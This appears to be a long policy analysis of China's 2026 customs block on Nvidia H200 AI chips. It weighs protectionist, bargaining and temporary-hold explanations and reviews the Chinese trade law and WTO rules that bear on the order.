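That autumn, customs officers began strict checks on semiconductor shipments at major ports, according to three people cited in the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Customs had previously done little to stop chips as long as importers paid the duty. The officers first looked for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds, to make sure companies were following instructions not to order them. One source said the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch those smuggled in breach of American controls. Some officials also examined whether companies had made false declarations in the past.

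An H200 arriving in late 2025 would therefore probably have faced inspection as a smuggled chip. The January instruction targeted H200s that Nvidia could soon sell legally under American rules. It also barred one model by name, whereas the earlier checks had covered a whole class of goods. The reported instruction is easier to believe because customs officers had enforced informal guidance on Nvidia chips during the autumn campaign, in coordination with the cyberspace regulator.

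All three episodes fit a policy of protection, but such a policy was harder to justify for the H200. According to the *Financial Times*, senior officials had concluded by October that Chinese chips performed comparably to the ones Nvidia made for China. They could tell a company to give up the H20 because a Chinese chip would do the same job, but the H200 was well ahead of anything made in China. Keeping it out would protect Huawei from its strongest competitor, but it would hurt Chinese companies training large models much more than keeping out the H20 would.

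### Making H200 buyers purchase Chinese chips

To limit that drawback, officials considered requiring companies to buy a certain ratio of domestic chips with each H200. Two of Reuters' sources said this was proposed at emergency meetings on 10 December 2025, two days after Trump's announcement. The Information described a similar quota in January, and later that month Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say* still described it as something officials had discussed. No outlet reported a figure for the ratio.

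Tom's Hardware suggested that companies might use H200s for training and domestic chips for inference, or running finished models. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators had favoured the same division when they first welcomed the H200. This division suits the hardware because Chinese chips were further behind in training than in inference.

The effect would depend on whether officials counted chips or processing power. Under a one-for-one rule, a company buying 100,000 H200s would also have to buy 100,000 Chinese chips, which could be cheap, weak ones. If officials counted processing power, the company would need about 132,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, because the H200's rated processing power is 32% higher. Under either rule, each imported H200 would bring in revenue for a Chinese chipmaker.

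A quota would help Huawei's software less. Companies that ran their models on Chinese chips would have to adapt them to CANN, which would give Huawei some of the feedback and developers it needed. But their engineers would still train new models with CUDA, and the quota would require companies only to buy Chinese chips, not to use them.

The proposal is some of the best evidence for the protection view. If officials' only concern had been that the H200 was unsafe, they would have gained nothing by making its buyers also buy a Huawei chip. The proposal also came up more than a month before the customs order. But it does not show that officials closed the border to protect Huawei. They may have closed it because they had not yet agreed on the quota.

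### Security concerns

People use "security" in this dispute to refer to two fears. One is that the United States will cut off supplies, which is a reason to build up a domestic industry and so is part of the case for protection. The other is that somebody could use the chips to spy on their owners, or could disable the chips. A government might ban a chip for that reason even if it had no chip industry to protect.

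The regulator's public allegations about backdoors concerned the H20. Similar worries were reported about the H200, but they were narrower. The approval plan Bloomberg described on 8 January excluded the military, the state and critical infrastructure, which The Decoder attributed to security concerns.

In May 2026, Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms* described a more specific worry in Beijing that someone might tamper with H200s or add hidden vulnerabilities during their required stop in the United States. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* gives the same account, but both articles rely on Reuters' sources, so neither confirms the other. Officials could have had this worry in January, when the American rules began requiring the stop, but nobody reported it then as a reason for the customs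 order.

In the same week as the order, MLex reported that China had separately banned a suite of foreign cybersecurity software, so officials were certainly thinking about the risks of foreign technology. But fear of backdoors explains a ban limited to sensitive users better than a ban on everyone. Officials who believed that every H200 was dangerous would probably not have let the country's largest internet companies install hundreds of thousands of them.

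### The objection from the January approvals

Yet within two weeks of the order, the government had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters. At the reported price, these chips would cost about $10.8 billion. Letting three of the country's biggest buyers spend that much with Nvidia would be an odd choice if officials wanted to reserve Chinese demand for Chinese chips.

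Defenders of the protection view reply that officials made an exception only for the companies that needed the H200 most and steered everyone else towards Chinese chips. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, published by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, supports this account. According to the paper, the government let a few developers of large general-purpose models buy the chip while directing technology companies and data centres to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. It also reports that smaller companies with "less acute computing needs" were being drawn to Chinese chips, and that the general uncertainty was helping Chinese chipmakers.

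This is close to the captive market that Heim had described for the H20. A smaller company planning a data centre could not count on getting H200s, so it had reason to order Chinese chips even if officials never formally refused its application. The approved chips were also only about a fifth of the two million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered.

The MERICS analysis is inconclusive, partly because it gives no figures for what smaller companies bought. Reuters reported that other companies were joining a queue for approval, which suggests that officials had not ruled them out, but it did not know what criteria officials were using. Wendy Chang, a senior analyst at MERICS, called the approvals "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the leading AI companies still needed Nvidia's chips to keep pace. She thought the government was balancing two goals and did not always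 put Huawei's interests first.

The choice of which companies to exempt also fits the theory poorly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the money and engineers to improve Huawei's software the most, and they would find the most faults in its chips. By exempting them, officials gave up much of the benefit that protection was supposed to bring. A quota would have recovered some of that benefit, but Asia Times reports only a much softer condition from late January, that companies could buy the H200 but should consider local chips first.

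A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains limiting access to the H200 better than it explains barring the chip entirely. Regulators had been discussing limited access since at least 9 December, when the *Financial Times* reported their plans, according to Reuters' *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2025). The approvals fit those plans well, but an instruction to keep out every H200 fits them only if officials meant it to last just until they had decided who could buy.

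A later ban gives the theory some further support. On 15 May 2026 China stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, an Nvidia gaming card, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. AI companies that could not get H200s had been using the card instead. If officials wanted those companies to move to Chinese chips, they had good reason to block the card too. But they gave no explanation for this ban either, and they imposed it in the week that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive were in Beijing, so they may also have been thinking of the negotiations.

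## The view that Beijing was bargaining with Washington

In January 2026, Trump was planning to visit Beijing in April, and the H200 gave Chinese officials something to bargain with before then. Two analysts offered this explanation in Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* (2026), which made the customs order public. Reva Goujon, a geopolitical strategist at the research firm Rhodium Group, said Beijing was testing "what bigger concessions they can get to dismantle US-led tech controls". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said Beijing believed the United States was "desperate to sell AI chips to China" and so thought it could extract concessions "in exchange for license approvals".

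Both were inferring a motive from the circumstances. Neither claimed to have heard it from a Chinese official.

McGuire probably used "license approvals" to mean China's own permission to import the chips. The phrase normally means American export licences, but Washington grants those, so Beijing could not offer them in a bargain. DW (2026), Deutsche Welle's Chinese version of the story, instead describes Beijing as seeking concessions on the American licences. On that reading, Chinese officials wanted better terms for buying chips, such as fewer conditions on the H200 or access to more powerful ones. Goujon had a broader deal in mind, in which China would buy H200s if Washington relaxed its other technology controls.

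### Why refusing might have seemed worthwhile

The Trump administration would take a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China, or about $5.7 billion if Nvidia sold as many chips as CNAS thought the American cap allowed. It also expected the sales to slow Huawei down. Chinese officials could deny Washington both benefits by refusing the chips. They could also let the chips in at any time without publicly reversing themselves, because they had published no order.

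Their experience with the H20 may have encouraged Chinese officials to bargain over the H200. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that the Trump administration framed its decision to allow H20 sales in July 2025 as a bargaining chip with China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* says some sources believed that Chinese officials then blocked the H20 to gain leverage in trade talks. Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October and offered the H200 less than six weeks later.

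Chinese officials could have concluded that refusing the weak H20 chip had got them the H200, which has 6.7 times the processing power. If they refused the H200 too, Washington might offer Blackwell chips, which Trump had kept out of the October talks. "We're not talking about the Blackwell," he told reporters afterwards, according to Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025). But Huang had lobbied Trump for months to allow H200 sales, so China's refusal of the H20 may have had little to do with the offer.

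The leverage view depends on Washington wanting the sales more than Beijing wanted the chips. That was clearly untrue of Chinese companies, which had ordered two million of them. In May, Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters that shortages of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to ration access. The assumption is more plausible for the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use domestic chips. If refusing the H200 helped Huawei while the talks went on, officials could keep refusing for a long time, and Washington had more reason to take the refusal seriously. Officials could therefore have wanted both to gain leverage and to protect domestic chipmakers, which makes the motives hard to tell apart.

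No outlet has reported a specific Chinese demand. Besides Blackwell chips, an obvious candidate is the equipment for making advanced chips, which the United States has also restricted since 2022. A government seeking self-reliance would probably value that equipment more than finished chips. Officials in Beijing may also have wanted a more modest concession, such as a promise of no new controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argued in May that Chinese officials could tolerate the existing controls if Washington did not "dramatically escalate them overnight".

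### The talks and the Chinese decisions

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, under a truce that had ended the previous year's trade war and was due to expire in November.

| Date | Talks and American decisions | Chinese steps on the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea | None; the US still bars the chip |
| 8–10 December | Trump announces H200 sales | Emergency meetings discuss a domestic-chip quota |
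| 7 January 2026 | US agencies are still working on licences | News emerges that officials have asked companies to pause orders |
| 13–14 January | BIS issues its rule | Officials limit purchases; the customs order becomes public |
| Late January | Huang visits China | Officials approve purchases by three companies |
| 14–15 May | Trump visits Beijing | No H200s delivered yet |
| July | No summit | Officials reportedly offer limited purchases for training |
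| August | No summit | First deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent become public |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington; truce extended by two months | No large-scale approval |
| 16 November | US announces new chip restrictions | Large-scale imports still blocked |
| 18–19 November | Trump visits Shenzhen and meets Xi | No reported change |

### The approvals during Huang's visit

The January approvals fit the leverage view fairly well. Semafor described them as a sign of "a nascent US-China rapprochement" ahead of Trump's trip. By approving purchases while Nvidia's chief executive was in China, Chinese officials could show Washington that sales were possible and that Beijing controlled them.

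But nobody reported an American concession in the two weeks between the customs order and the approvals, and a negotiator would normally want something in return for approving 400,000 chips. The best defense of the bargaining view is that officials gave up very little, because they could still stop the chips after approving them. No H200s had arrived by the time Trump reached Beijing in May.

Nvidia also needed American licences, so Chinese officials may not have been responsible for the whole delay. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames China's purchase restrictions, but CSIS's *Export Controls* attributes the poor outlook for shipments to restrictions by both governments.

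### What the presidents said about chips in May

If officials had blocked the H200 to gain leverage for Trump's visit, they would likely have used it when he came. He arrived in mid-May, a month later than planned, and the American side looked eager to sell. Semafor's *Nvidia snubbed from Trump China trip to avoid awkward conversations* reports that Trump told Huang at the last minute that he wanted him to come, and that Huang flew to Alaska to join the presidential plane. But Fudan University cites Chinese press reports that Nvidia had arranged this two days earlier, and notes that some observers saw his presence as a signal to Beijing.

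That week Reuters also reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* describes this as "a partial commercial concession" and dates it to shortly after the presidents met. Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* places the reports before the summit. Either way, the clearance gave Chinese officials little to bargain for, because they were themselves keeping the H200 out.

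Greer, the US trade representative, said afterwards, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." Hunnicutt reports that Greer also called H200 imports a "sovereign decision" for China. If the administration had been desperate to sell the chips, it would probably have pressed harder.

Trump's account was less clear. Fudan University records that he first said the issue "didn't come up", but according to World Trade Scanner he also suggested that "something could happen" on Nvidia sales. Sinolytics concludes that the H200 came up during the visit but was not a central topic. Greer's statement is compatible with this, since it covered only the bilateral meeting and concerned American export controls rather than Chinese imports. Lower-ranking officials could have discussed a deal elsewhere.

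Trivium argued that Beijing no longer saw looser American chip controls as a top priority, because the controls forced Chinese companies to work with Chinese chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) likewise said China felt less urgency about getting relief from the controls. If so, Chinese officials had little reason to trade H200 purchases for such relief, which would undermine Goujon's explanation.

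This is a serious objection, but Trivium and MLex both inferred Beijing's priorities largely from the same evidence, the absence of chip controls as a topic at the summit. Chinese officials might also have stayed silent because they expected a refusal or were saving the subject for Xi's visit to Washington.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Five weeks before that visit, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relayed a *Financial Times* report that the first sizeable batches had reached the mainland. Chinese officials may have intended the deliveries as a friendly gesture to Trump, though they could have made a larger and more public one. The deliveries also fit the plan for limited purchases that The Information had reported in July. The NDRC was still deciding each purchase separately, and regulators wanted most of the licensed chips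 kept outside the mainland.

The Washington summit produced no visible bargain involving chips. Its main economic result was a two-month extension of the truce, which *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes as leaving technology restrictions and other central questions for the next round of talks. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the governments started a dialogue on AI but left their technology competition unresolved. Six weeks later, Chinese officials were still withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

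The leverage view holds that officials blocked the chip to win something from Trump's spring visit. Its main difficulty is that Beijing kept most of the restriction in place through two summits and received no publicly known concession on other technology controls, while Chinese developers went without badly needed computing power for most of a year.

On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere in the world would also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule restricted a way for Chinese companies to use American chips without importing them.

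China's commerce ministry said the US restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry used that phrase to describe them. These responses count against the idea that Beijing had stopped caring about American controls. However, neither ministry's quoted remarks mention the H200, and officials who wanted to use it as leverage would have had an obvious chance to raise it, at least in private.

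The presidents met two days later, on 19 November. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that they promised more cooperation on AI. Trump appeared willing to let American companies keep selling less advanced chips while he continued to restrict the most sophisticated ones. China would still be unable to buy Blackwell chips, and would be offered more of the less advanced chips it was already refusing.

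Chinese officials also had a stronger form of leverage. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in November. Restoring the ban could deprive American manufacturers of materials, whereas refusing H200s mainly reduced Nvidia's sales. Rhodium Group had seen the American reversal on the H20 in 2025 as an implicit acknowledgement that China's "coercive leverage" worked. China could still have used the H200 as leverage, but the stronger option makes it less likely that the chip was central to its bargaining.

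### If Washington never paid the price

A defender of the leverage view can reply that Chinese officials kept refusing because Washington never gave them what they wanted. This is consistent with the known facts, since the United States did not relax its controls on Blackwell chips and added new restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump may also have been unable to offer more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) describes divisions in his cabinet over advanced American chips reaching China, and an analyst quoted by China Money Network expected Democrats in the next Congress to push for stricter controls.

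This reply can explain almost anything officials did, because it treats letting chips in as a gesture and keeping them out as pressure. Testing it would require knowing what they had asked for. A record of the talks, or testimony from a participant, could show whether anyone had linked H200 imports to a particular American control, but no such evidence is public.

Beijing's response to a real concession would also help test the leverage view. If Washington relaxed its controls on chipmaking equipment, for example, and large H200 imports followed within weeks, the view would become much more convincing. If the chips stayed out, its defenders would have to argue that the concession was too small.

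Nvidia has made that test harder. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang the previous week, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Its sales forecast included none either, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia now has less reason to lobby for a deal, so refusing the chips gives Beijing less leverage. Chinese officials could still offer to admit the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

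## The view that it was a temporary hold while import rules were written

A third view is that Chinese officials meant to let in some H200s but had not worked out how many, or for whom, and blocked the chips at the border so that companies could not fill their data centres before the rules were ready. The protection and bargaining explanations both assume that officials had decided by mid-January to refuse the H200.

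### Why officials might stop imports before rationing them

Chinese regulators were discussing limits well before the customs order. Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed* describes two proposals that followed Trump's December announcement. One would have capped a company's Nvidia hardware purchases in proportion to the domestic chips it had or planned to buy. The other would have kept the H200 out of sensitive sectors such as finance and energy. According to The Decoder, The Information's sources said officials saw American chips as a stopgap while domestic manufacturers caught up. Officials with that view would want Chinese companies to buy some H200s, but fewer than they would buy without limits.

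A cap is hard to impose when buyers expect it, because they have a reason to order early. Chinese companies had already ordered two million H200s, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Suppose officials were going to settle on a total of 200,000, roughly the ceiling The Information reported in July. If the border had been open and Nvidia had American licences, it could have delivered three and a half times that number from stock before officials agreed on a cap.

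Asking companies to pause new orders would not have been enough, since some server makers had reportedly placed orders they could not change. On this view, the two January instructions worked together, with the border order stopping chips that companies had already ordered.

According to Reuters, The Information also gave preventing stockpiling as the motive for the pause on 7 January. Its account relied on people familiar with the matter, whereas the bargaining view came from outside analysts.

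This view gained support on 15 January, the day after Reuters reported the customs order, when Nikkei Asia reported that the central government was drafting rules on how many advanced AI chips companies could buy from foreign makers, citing two people familiar with the matter. The rules would probably limit the total volume but allow Nvidia some sales, according to Business Recorder's *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports* (2026). If officials were drafting an import limit in the same week that customs stopped the chips, the simplest explanation is that customs was waiting for the rules.

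Reuters could not immediately verify the Nikkei story, and Nvidia declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips* describes the measures as only under consideration. Neither summary connects the drafting to the customs order, so some officials could have been writing a quota while others wanted to block H200s entirely.

The instruction to buy only when "necessary" also fits a temporary hold. Officials would not have needed the exception if they had settled on a ban, and they could have defined it if their rules were finished. However, Chinese officials had asked companies in 2025 whether their H20 purchases were necessary, so the vague wording may have been their usual practice. One of Reuters' sources gave stronger evidence by calling the instruction a ban "for now".

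### The approvals of 28 January

According to The Standard, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the approvals for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which covered more than 400,000 chips in total. Other companies were queuing for later approvals, but it was unclear how many would get them.

The approvals came with conditions that officials were still deciding. A fifth source said the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders. That complaint is odd if the terms were unsettled, but companies may have seen a draft, or officials may have settled only some of the conditions.

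On 29 January Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had received no such information and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. The next day Reuters reported that the AI developer DeepSeek had also won approval. Two people said the industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, and one of them said the NDRC was deciding the conditions (The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*). A company could therefore have both ministries' approval and still be unable to buy because the NDRC had not finished setting the conditions.

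One outlet did put a figure on the long-discussed domestic-chip quota. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported on 29 January that the approvals came under a mandate fixing the ratio of Nvidia products to domestic chips. The effect would depend on what officials counted:

| If the 70:30 ratio applied to | Buyers of 400,000 H200s would also need |
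|---|---|
| Number of chips | About 171,000 domestic chips |
| Spending, at $27,000 per H200 | About $4.6 billion of domestic chips |
| Rated processing power | About 226,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs |

MLex did not describe its sources, and its report fits poorly with Reuters' account from the same week that the conditions were still undecided. The ratio may have come from a draft that the NDRC later changed. The evidence is too thin to treat it as a rule companies had to follow.

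The approvals are the best evidence that the hold was temporary. Officials are unlikely to have approved 400,000 chips a fortnight after closing the border for good. If they were still writing the rules, they might well have approved their most important buyers first and settled the terms later. Global Trade Alert, relying on news reports, recorded the approvals as a liberalising measure in force from 28 January, but the companies still could not import the chips.

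### What became of the conditions

For the first few weeks, the American side was also holding up sales. The Trump administration was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the proposed licence terms, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 4 February. One disputed term was a "know-your-customer" requirement, meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Wang and Delach add that the State Department was pressing for tighter rules. Few chips could have shipped anyway, so the NDRC could take its time over the Chinese conditions.

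Later in February, Washington granted a licence for what Nvidia called "small amounts" of H200s for specific Chinese customers. On 17 March, a person familiar with the situation told Reuters that Beijing had approved purchases by multiple companies. Huang said the same day that Nvidia had licences for many customers in China, had received orders from many of them and was restarting production. *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs* (Freifeld, 2026) also quotes a source at a Chinese company who did not know whether the government had given final approval, though Nvidia had told the company it could place orders. The article describes the January approvals as preliminary, which helps explain why they had not led to deliveries.

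By mid-May the sales had stalled again. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026), relying on Reuters, reports that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, where pressure was growing to block the purchases or review them more strictly. The State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on supply chain security, which set off a wider search for foreign dependencies in critical technology. These regulations are the closest thing to published law on the H200 purchases, but TrendForce does not report that either one limited them.

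The conditions became clearer in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be allowed to buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why. The government had not yet set the total, which might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A source independently told the *South China Morning Post* that limited purchases were coming. Feng reports in *Game-changer?* (2026) that applicants would have to explain why a domestic chip would not do. Analysts quoted there called the plan a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips while domestic manufacturers developed better ones.

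In reporting this plan, The Information wrote that Beijing "had not yet given local companies permission" to buy the chip. Taken literally, this contradicts the reports of approvals in January and March. Both accounts can be true if the earlier approvals were only agreements in principle and the NDRC had never completed the terms that would have let companies use them.

The July plan resembled the one Nikkei's sources had described in January, which allowed some sales but limited the total. But the July limit was less than half of what officials had approved for three companies on 28 January, and far below what Washington would permit. TrendForce reports that each authorised customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s under the American licences, so ten customers could have bought 750,000.

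In August, as small batches began to arrive, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again, subject to NDRC approval, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. By then China was rationing the chip. A company applied, justified its request and waited for the NDRC to decide. The government appears never to have published rules for this process, and companies learned of each change from officials, Nvidia or its partners.

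Officials may have written rules even though no text was published. Tom's Hardware reported that the limits under discussion in December were to reach companies through informal "window guidance", so outsiders might have had difficulty telling a finished quota from an unfinished one.

### How Chinese law restricts an import

Chinese law has procedures for banning, limiting or temporarily stopping an import. Under the Foreign Trade Law as in force in January 2026, companies may import goods freely unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The government may restrict or prohibit imports on grounds that include national security. It may also restrict them to establish a particular domestic industry or speed up its development, though the law does not mention prohibition on this ground. Officials who wanted to shelter Huawei therefore had a lawful reason to limit H200 imports.

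The commerce ministry, working with other agencies, must publish catalogues of the goods it restricts or prohibits. With the State Council's approval, it can also temporarily restrict or prohibit specific goods not in any catalogue. A hold on the H200 could have been exactly this kind of temporary restriction.

The State Council's Regulations on the Administration of the Import and Export of Goods contain more detailed rules. The government uses quotas for imports restricted by quantity and licences for other restricted imports. It must publish the catalogue of restricted imports at least 21 days before the catalogue takes effect or, in an emergency, no later than the day it takes effect. An agency has 30 days to decide on an import licence application.

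The ordinary quota procedure would have been awkward for the H200. Agencies are supposed to announce each year's total by 31 July of the previous year, take applications in August and allocate the quota by the end of October. A quota for 2026 would therefore have had to be announced by 31 July 2025, more than four months before Trump said he would allow the sales. Officials who wanted to ration the chip quickly had a practical reason to avoid this procedure, or to use the temporary power until they could set up something more lasting.

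Customs officers act at the end of this process. Under the Customs Law, an importer must declare goods truthfully and present any required licence, and customs may not release restricted goods without one. Customs officers enforce prohibitions and restrictions that rest on a law, a regulation, a State Council provision or a ministry rule made under one of these. An instruction to keep out the H200 should therefore have had such a legal basis, but no agency has identified one.

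The order may have a secret legal basis. The Foreign Trade Law requires the commerce ministry to publish its catalogues, but the law's sentence on temporary decisions does not mention publication. But the ministry often publishes restrictions it wants foreigners to notice. When it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, it named the materials in a public announcement.

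A published text would have done much to show whether the order was a ban or a pause. Listing the chips in the catalogue of prohibited imports would have made it a ban. A temporary decision would have suggested a pause, and a listing in the catalogue of restricted imports would have suggested a rationing system. The government published none of these, so outsiders have to infer what officials intended from what they later did.

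### Informal instruction as a method

Officials can issue an informal instruction within a day, vary it from company to company and withdraw it without admitting a change of policy. This suited a government that was still undecided. Between January and August, Chinese officials approved purchases, discouraged them and approved them again without amending any public rule.

The informal system also gave officials leverage over the companies. Without a published quota, ByteDance did not know what it was entitled to ask for. It had to persuade the NDRC each time and could not easily complain that another company had received better terms.

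This flexibility left companies uncertain. A buyer that did not know in March whether its approval was final could not sensibly plan a data centre around the chips, and Nvidia had to decide how many to make without knowing how many China would admit. This may have reduced imports further than officials intended, because a cautious company would order domestic chips that it was sure of receiving.

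Chinese courts offer little help against such instructions. Companies can sue over many administrative acts, but a 2018 Supreme People's Court interpretation excludes "administrative guidance". A company could argue that an instruction it dared not disobey was an order rather than guidance, but it would need to prove what officials had told it in private. A customs officer's refusal to release a particular shipment is easier to challenge because it is a decision about identifiable goods. If customs had warned brokers not to file declarations, as some accounts of the January order suggest, companies would have had no such refusal to challenge.

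### The WTO rules on publication and import bans

As a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), China must follow the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Three GATT articles are most relevant to the order.

Article X requires members to publish trade rules "of general application" promptly, so that governments and traders can learn of them. A member may not enforce a new restriction on imports before officially publishing it. China could reply that private advice to a few companies is not a rule of general application. That defence might work for the purchase instruction, but an order to keep a named chip out of the country, whoever the importer is, looks much more general. China also made a stricter promise in its 2001 WTO accession protocol, which commits it to enforce only trade measures that it has published and made readily available.

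Article XI prohibits bans and restrictions on imports other than duties, taxes and similar charges. It covers quotas, import licences and "other measures". Its few exceptions mostly concern farm products and temporary shortages, and none fits AI chips. An import ban is not exempt just because it is meant to be short. Article XVIII of the same agreement gives some developing countries room to protect new industries, but they must first notify the other members.

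Article XI can apply even when a government issues no written order. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled on a complaint from the European Economic Community about Japanese semiconductors. Japan's trade ministry had monitored chipmakers' costs and pressed them not to export below cost, although no law obliged them to comply. The panel's test was whether companies had sufficient incentives to follow the guidance and whether the system depended essentially on government action. It found that both were true and that Japan was restricting exports. The customs order would be an easier case because customs can physically stop the goods. The test would matter more for the instruction to buy only when necessary.

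The conditions attached to the approvals may also conflict with the accession protocol, in which China promised not to make permission to import depend on whether competing domestic suppliers exist, or on requirements such as local content or doing research in China. A rule that H200 buyers must also buy domestic chips would be hard to reconcile with that promise. So would the July requirement to explain why a domestic chip would not be adequate, and perhaps the January exception for research with universities.

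China's best defence would be Article XXI, the security exception. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances including war or another "emergency in international relations". It also covers trade that supplies a military establishment, and it lets a member withhold information whose disclosure would harm its security. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that governments are not the sole judges of whether such an emergency exists. China could point to its technology rivalry with the United States and its fears about tampering. A quota tied to purchases of Huawei chips would be harder to justify as protection against a backdoor.

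### Why nobody seems to have challenged it

No legal challenge to the H200 order has been reported, either at the WTO or in a Chinese court. One difficulty is that a government challenging an unwritten measure has to prove what the measure is and that the other government is responsible for it, and the only public evidence here is anonymous statements to reporters.

Governments can successfully challenge unwritten trade restrictions at the WTO. The European Union, the United States and Japan won a case against Argentina over unwritten demands that importers export more or use more local content, among other things. They used officials' public statements, company documents and press reports to show that the demands existed. But Chinese officials have been much more discreet about the H200 than Argentine officials were about their policy. The Argentine case also took more than two and a half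 years, from the European request for consultations in May 2012 to the appeal ruling in January 2015. The WTO does not normally order compensation for past losses, so a government can lift a temporary restriction before anyone obtains a useful ruling against it.

Only governments can bring WTO disputes, so Nvidia would have had to persuade one to act. The obvious candidate was the United States, which had weak reasons to do so. When China filed a WTO complaint against American chip export controls in December 2022, Washington answered that the WTO could not review questions of national security. Arguing the opposite about a Chinese restriction on the same kind of chip would have been awkward. The WTO's appeals body had also been unable to hear cases since late 2019, so China could have blocked an adverse ruling by appealing it. In May 2026, the US trade representative called the imports a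 "sovereign decision" for China, which suggests that Washington was not preparing a complaint.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is a WTO member in its own right and could in principle have complained. The companies had the most direct interest but also the most to lose, because ByteDance and Alibaba needed NDRC approval for later purchases and Nvidia wanted long-term access to the Chinese market.

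### When a hold lasts most of a year

The most serious objection to this view is that seven months passed between the customs order and the first reported deliveries of any size. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong in November. Whatever officials had intended in January, companies could not train models in mainland China on newly imported H200s in the spring of 2026. The delay also made the chips less attractive, because Nvidia was preparing to release Rubin, two generations newer, in the second half of the year.

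It is also not obvious why the rules should have taken so long to write. Officials were discussing a quota in December 2025 and had still not settled the total in July 2026. If the government can inspect chips at its major ports within weeks of deciding to, it could probably have agreed on a number in less than seven months if it had wanted to.

A defender of this view can argue that Washington caused some of the delay and that strict rationing is different from a ban. Chinese officials let in some H200s and set up a procedure for considering requests for more. The selective policy that MERICS had described early in the year was still in place in August. The January hold may have led to tighter limits than companies had hoped.

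That answer explains why there was a ration but not its size. Officials didn't need to keep hundreds of thousands of chips out of the country for months to write rules about them. By August, the *Financial Times*' sources were instead saying that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Officials could have stopped the chips in January because they were undecided, and kept most of them out later because they had come to favor protecting domestic chipmakers. If so, they probably changed their minds between mid-March, when Nvidia was telling customers that they could place orders, and mid-May, when those customers were pulling back because of guidance from Beijing.

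## How many H200s entered mainland China after the order

By November 2026, mainland China had probably received 30,000 to 50,000 H200s through official channels, and very probably fewer than 100,000. Chinese companies had ordered about two million.

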